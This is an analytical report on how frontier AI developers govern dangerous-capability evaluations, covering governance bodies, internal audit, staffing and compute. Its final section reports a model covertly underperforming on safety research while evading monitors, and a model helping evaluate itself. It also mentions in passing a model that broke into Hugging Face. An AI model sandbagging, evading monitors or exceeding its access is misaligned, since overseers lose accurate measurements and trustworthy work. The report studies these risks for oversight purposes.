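The board and the Trust have to approve a report themselves when "marginal risk" plays a major role in the decision to go ahead. This is the argument that a model adds little danger because competitors' models already pose similar risks. Requiring their approval is sensible, because any company in a race can make that argument. But the Responsible Scaling Officer interprets the policy, and so would normally judge whether the argument played a major role and therefore whether their approval is needed.

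Anthropic also gives the full report to at least 200 employees, and a minimally redacted version to all staff with regular clearance. OpenAI's employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, subject to limits on sensitive information. Anthropic's approach is better for catching errors, because a person who doesn't know about a problem won't think to ask for the summary.

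Google DeepMind has published less. The February 2025 version of its framework refers to corporate governance bodies, such as its AGI Safety Council, that review the company's response when a model reaches an alert threshold. It does not set out who sits on them or how they settle disagreements. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) gave Google DeepMind 12% for risk governance, against 35% for OpenAI and 49% for Anthropic. Within that category, Google DeepMind did better on its rules for whether to proceed with a model, earning at least half marks. These scores measure written commitments, so a company with good unpublished procedures would still score badly.

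### Three lines of defence

Banks and other regulated businesses often divide responsibility for risk into three lines of defence. The first line takes the risks and manages them day to day. At an AI company, this line is the research and product teams and their managers. The second line advises the first and challenges its decisions. The third line is internal audit, which checks whether the other two are doing their jobs and reports to the board instead of to management.

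A separate evaluation team belongs mostly in the second line. An auditor might pick a past release and, without repeating the team's biology tests, check whether the team tested the version that customers received, whether anybody moved an alert threshold after seeing the score, and whether the evaluators' warnings reached the chief executive unchanged. These checks can find failures that a better capability evaluation would miss, such as Anthropic's eleven-month gap in its misuse classifiers and the missing monitoring on the OpenAI research model that broke into Hugging Face.

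In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023), the AI governance researcher Jonas Schuett argued that internal auditors could identify ineffective practices, give the board a more accurate picture of the risk and offer whistleblowers somebody to approach. He also accepted that audit adds friction, that senior management can capture it, and that its value depends on whether the auditors are good enough to spot bad practices. The last problem is serious in this field because an auditor who doesn't understand elicitation could confirm that every test took place on time without noticing that the tests were too weak to find anything.

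Few developers have committed to anything close to the full model. Stelling and colleagues gave seven of twelve companies zero for internal audit, and Microsoft scored highest at 50%. None had clearly set up a central team to coordinate AI risk management. Only G42, an Abu Dhabi technology company, had a dedicated risk committee at management level.

Stelling and colleagues found a detailed role for an executive risk officer only at Anthropic, but could not tell whether its Responsible Scaling Officer belonged to the first line of defense or the second. Under version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the officer seems to belong to both, because the same person approves decisions to develop and deploy models, oversees compliance with the policy and receives complaints about violations.

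To limit this conflict, Anthropic lets staff report suspected violations anonymously and choose a recipient other than the officer. At least one possible recipient is an executive who doesn't report to the officer, and complaints about the officer can go to a member of the board. The board also gets quarterly updates on all such reports. These protections are useful, but they depend on an employee noticing a problem and deciding to report it, whereas an internal auditor would actively look for violations.

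Governance is also where developers could improve most by copying one another. A company that adopted the best existing commitment on each point would score 75% on governance, while the median company scores 20%. That gap is wider than for identifying, analysing or treating risks. Developers can adopt reporting lines that banks already use, but nobody has worked out how to measure some of the dangers.

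### Testimony, records and disputes

It is harder to show that any of these structures changes what companies do. Much of the evidence comes from anonymous sources, and the companies dispute some of it.

GPT-4o is the best-known case. In July 2024 The Washington Post, citing three unnamed people, reported that OpenAI's safety staff had felt pressure to rush a new set of tests for catastrophic risks because the company's leaders had already set a May launch date. An unnamed member of the preparedness team told the newspaper that the schedule had been squeezed and the tests took a single week, but that this was enough time to complete them. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company had not cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

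The two sides therefore disagreed more about whether the events mattered than about what happened. No public evidence suggests that the tests missed a dangerous ability in GPT-4o, and in the system card it released that August, almost three months after the launch, OpenAI rated the model within the limits for release. But the harmless outcome doesn't show that the process was sound, because if the model had had a dangerous ability, the evaluators would have had to find it within a week and then persuade the leaders who had picked the launch date to change it.

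Anthropic's October 2024 account of lapses in its testing is stronger evidence, because the company was reporting on itself. Outsiders could hardly have discovered the missing elicitation techniques. The case also suggests that a lack of independence isn't always the problem, since a more independent team would have faced the same crowded testing schedule and probably made the same mistakes.

Counting public failures is a poor way to compare structures because it makes developers that disclose their lapses look worse than those that don't. Anthropic, for example, has the highest governance score of the twelve companies but has also admitted an unusually large number of errors.

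In February 2025 OpenAI described its preparedness team as the one that identified, forecast and measured frontier capabilities and potential catastrophic risks. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded the team at the end of July 2026 and gave its work to senior staff in existing teams. OpenAI replied that it had not disbanded the team. A spokesperson said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to Saachi Jain, the head of safety.

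Constantin notes that neither side disputes the division of the work by subject. In May, OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework still listed a head of preparedness among the people who could propose changes to it. The spokesperson's statement did not mention that role.

Dividing the work may improve individual tests, since a cybersecurity evaluator learns more from sitting with security specialists, but it makes dangers that cross subjects easier to miss. A model that is fairly good at both hacking and hiding its reasoning could worry somebody who sees both results, even if neither specialist is alarmed. The head of safety would have to combine the results. Testing clearly continued after the reported change, because OpenAI reached its first conclusion about Astra's cybersecurity abilities about a week later.

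A few weeks later OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety and alignment staff. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni told the company's oversight bodies that they had acted within its norms, and that the dismissals were making former colleagues afraid to speak. Much of their account concerns contact with outside safety groups. They wrote that OpenAI was still developing its policies for the Hugging Face investigation while it was under way. Their letter is signed, which makes it better evidence than anonymous testimony, but it gives one side of the dispute and can't establish whether the dismissals were justified.

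The letter shows how much work a few people were doing. One of the three had been METR's technical contact during the investigation, another had helped lead the work on safety cases, and the third had worked on alignment evaluations. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to spell out how employees may work with outside safety organisations. The request seems right whatever the reasons for the dismissals, because evaluators who don't know the rules will tend to share too little. Korbak and colleagues had also feared that OpenAI would use their departure to end its work with outside assessors, but in November OpenAI went ahead with the first embedded assessments, in which METR and other groups took part.

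| Episode | Type of evidence | Largely settled | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o tests, 2024 | Unnamed staff, company spokesperson | The tests took about a week | Whether haste weakened them |
| Anthropic's lapses, disclosed in 2024 | Company's own record | The lapses happened | Whether the risk was as small as Anthropic judged |
| Preparedness team, 2026 | Newspaper report, company denial | Separate leaders handle separate subjects | Whether the team still exists as a unit |
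| Dismissals at OpenAI, 2026 | Signed letter from those dismissed | Three safety staff lost their jobs | The reasons, and the effect on colleagues |

### Staff and computing power

Neither OpenAI's framework nor Anthropic's policy sets a minimum number of evaluators or a share of the budget for testing, so outsiders have to infer the scale of testing from scattered figures. When OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness in December 2025, it offered $555,000 a year plus equity, which suggests that people who can do this work are scarce.

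The backgrounds of the three dismissed employees suggest where developers find evaluation staff. Korbak had a doctorate in training language models with reinforcement learning and came from Anthropic, Wang had led a team at the UK AI Security Institute, and Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research. Wang and Balesni therefore came from organisations that test OpenAI's models from outside. Hiring from these organisations gives a developer experienced staff quickly, but it also takes staff from the groups that are supposed to check its work. An outside evaluator who hopes for such a job may also be reluctant to write a harsh report.

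An evaluation team also needs computing time, and whoever allocates it can prevent a bad result by never giving a test time to run. At OpenAI, the leadership that makes the launch decision also provides the resources to carry out the framework. At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer's duties include overseeing "the allocation of sufficient resources", but the policy doesn't define how much is sufficient.

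Anthropic's first policy set aside 1% of compute for elicitation, but the company dropped the figure in 2024 because specific methods can become outdated. One percent can be a lot. For the Llama 3 model with 405 billion parameters, 1% of the training compute is 3.8 × 10^23 FLOPs. Running a model takes roughly two FLOPs per parameter for each token, so the allowance would cover about 470 billion tokens. That is enough to run AISI's hacking suite about 26 times, with five attempts at each task and 50 million tokens per attempt. A fixed share also gives evaluators a figure to cite when a research team wants the same machines.

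Even a published commitment of computing power helps only if the company delivers it. In 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team working on aligning far more capable AI. Fortune reported in 2024, citing unnamed sources, that the team never received it. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, wrote publicly when he resigned that it had sometimes struggled to get computing power. The team did alignment research, but capability evaluations also compete with product development for computing power.

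### Launches, contractors and specialists

Demand for evaluators rises sharply before each launch. A developer that releases a model every ten weeks might need 30 people for two weeks of testing and 8 for the other eight weeks, an average of about 12. A team of 12 would look adequate in an annual budget but would have less than half the staff needed for testing.

Peaks in testing workload are worse when a developer has several product lines. If three lines each spend 20% of the year in testing, and their dates are unrelated, at least two will be in testing at the same time for about 10% of the year. If all three release twice as often, each spends 40% of the year in testing, and the time in which one model's tests compete with another's more than triples, to about 35%. A developer can avoid some of this overlap by staggering its launches, but only if somebody responsible for testing has a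 say in the dates.

The simplest solution is to employ more people than the average workload requires. Between launches, the extra staff could build new tests to replace those that have saturated. Managers may find it hard to justify employing them, because their work might not uncover a danger until a year later.

Contractors can cover part of a peak in evaluation work. The Frontier Model Forum says developers may hire expert red-teamers, or specialists who help interpret the results. A company may need a virologist for only two weeks in a quarter, and few virologists would want to work there full-time. But contractors need security checks, accounts and some practice with the model, so a developer that starts looking for them when the release candidate arrives will lose much of the testing period. Contractors also take what they learned with them when they leave.

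Evaluators need expertise in AI as well as in the subject being tested. OpenAI's framework acknowledges that the outside specialists who advise the Safety Advisory Group may not be experts in AI. A biologist can recognise a dangerous answer but may not know that a different prompt would have produced a better one, while an engineer can improve the prompt without noticing that the new answer removes a real obstacle. Pairing them is slower than having each work alone, but probably worth it for models near a threshold.

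### AI models as evaluation staff

Developers increasingly use AI models for evaluation work, and can put many to work at once without recruiting. Models can help with behavioural audits, write test questions, repair broken tools and summarise results.

This shortens the schedule only modestly, because people still do the slowest steps. In the earlier ten-day schedule, specialists spend six days testing the model by hand. If AI made all the automated runs, elicitation and drafting instantaneous, the team would still need those six days, a day for expert review and another for corrections and the decision, so the schedule would shrink from ten days to eight. AI could also speed up the developers, who would then send the evaluators more models to test.

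A more troubling problem arises when a model works on its own evaluation. In the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic disclosed that, under time pressure, it had used the model extensively to debug the infrastructure for the model's own tests and to analyse the results. Anthropic recognised that a misaligned model could use such access to influence the measurement of its abilities, but did not report that Opus 4.6 had done so. Still, this is a clear breach of the separation of duties, which should apply however trustworthy a model seems.

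This can go wrong without any intent on the model's part. If the model misinterprets a biology question, it may also miss an error in the grader's answer to that question, so neither the test nor the check detects the error.

*Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, describes a different problem with GPT-6 Astra. On matched coding tasks, Astra completed about 10% of the graded items when the work was framed as safety research and about 16% when it was framed as capabilities research. Astra did not say that it was doing worse work, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour. The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap.

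A safety team relying on Astra for such tasks would get about three-eighths less done than a capabilities team using the same model. OpenAI's result concerns safety research in general, so the gap may be smaller for routine evaluation work, such as fixing a crashed tool, and larger for tasks that look ethically doubtful, as many dangerous-capability tests do. An evaluator who asks a model to build a harder hacking test and gets a mediocre one can't easily tell whether the model couldn't do better or didn't try.

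A developer can check for this by giving a model the same work under both descriptions. An 80% chance of detecting a drop from 16% to 10% would require about 490 graded items under each description, and more if many items come from the same task. That is practical for an automated test, but a few disappointing results noticed during a launch week would be too few to support a conclusion.

The most practical precaution is to keep a new model from working on the tests used to evaluate it. An older model can do much of the same work, and the developer has more experience of how it behaves. A person should still approve any change to a grader or a threshold, and the team can rerun a few past evaluations after each change to see whether their scores have changed. If only the new model is good enough to repair a test, evaluators can have it propose the repair and ask someone else to apply it. This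 takes longer, so the developer has to allow for the extra time before setting the launch date.
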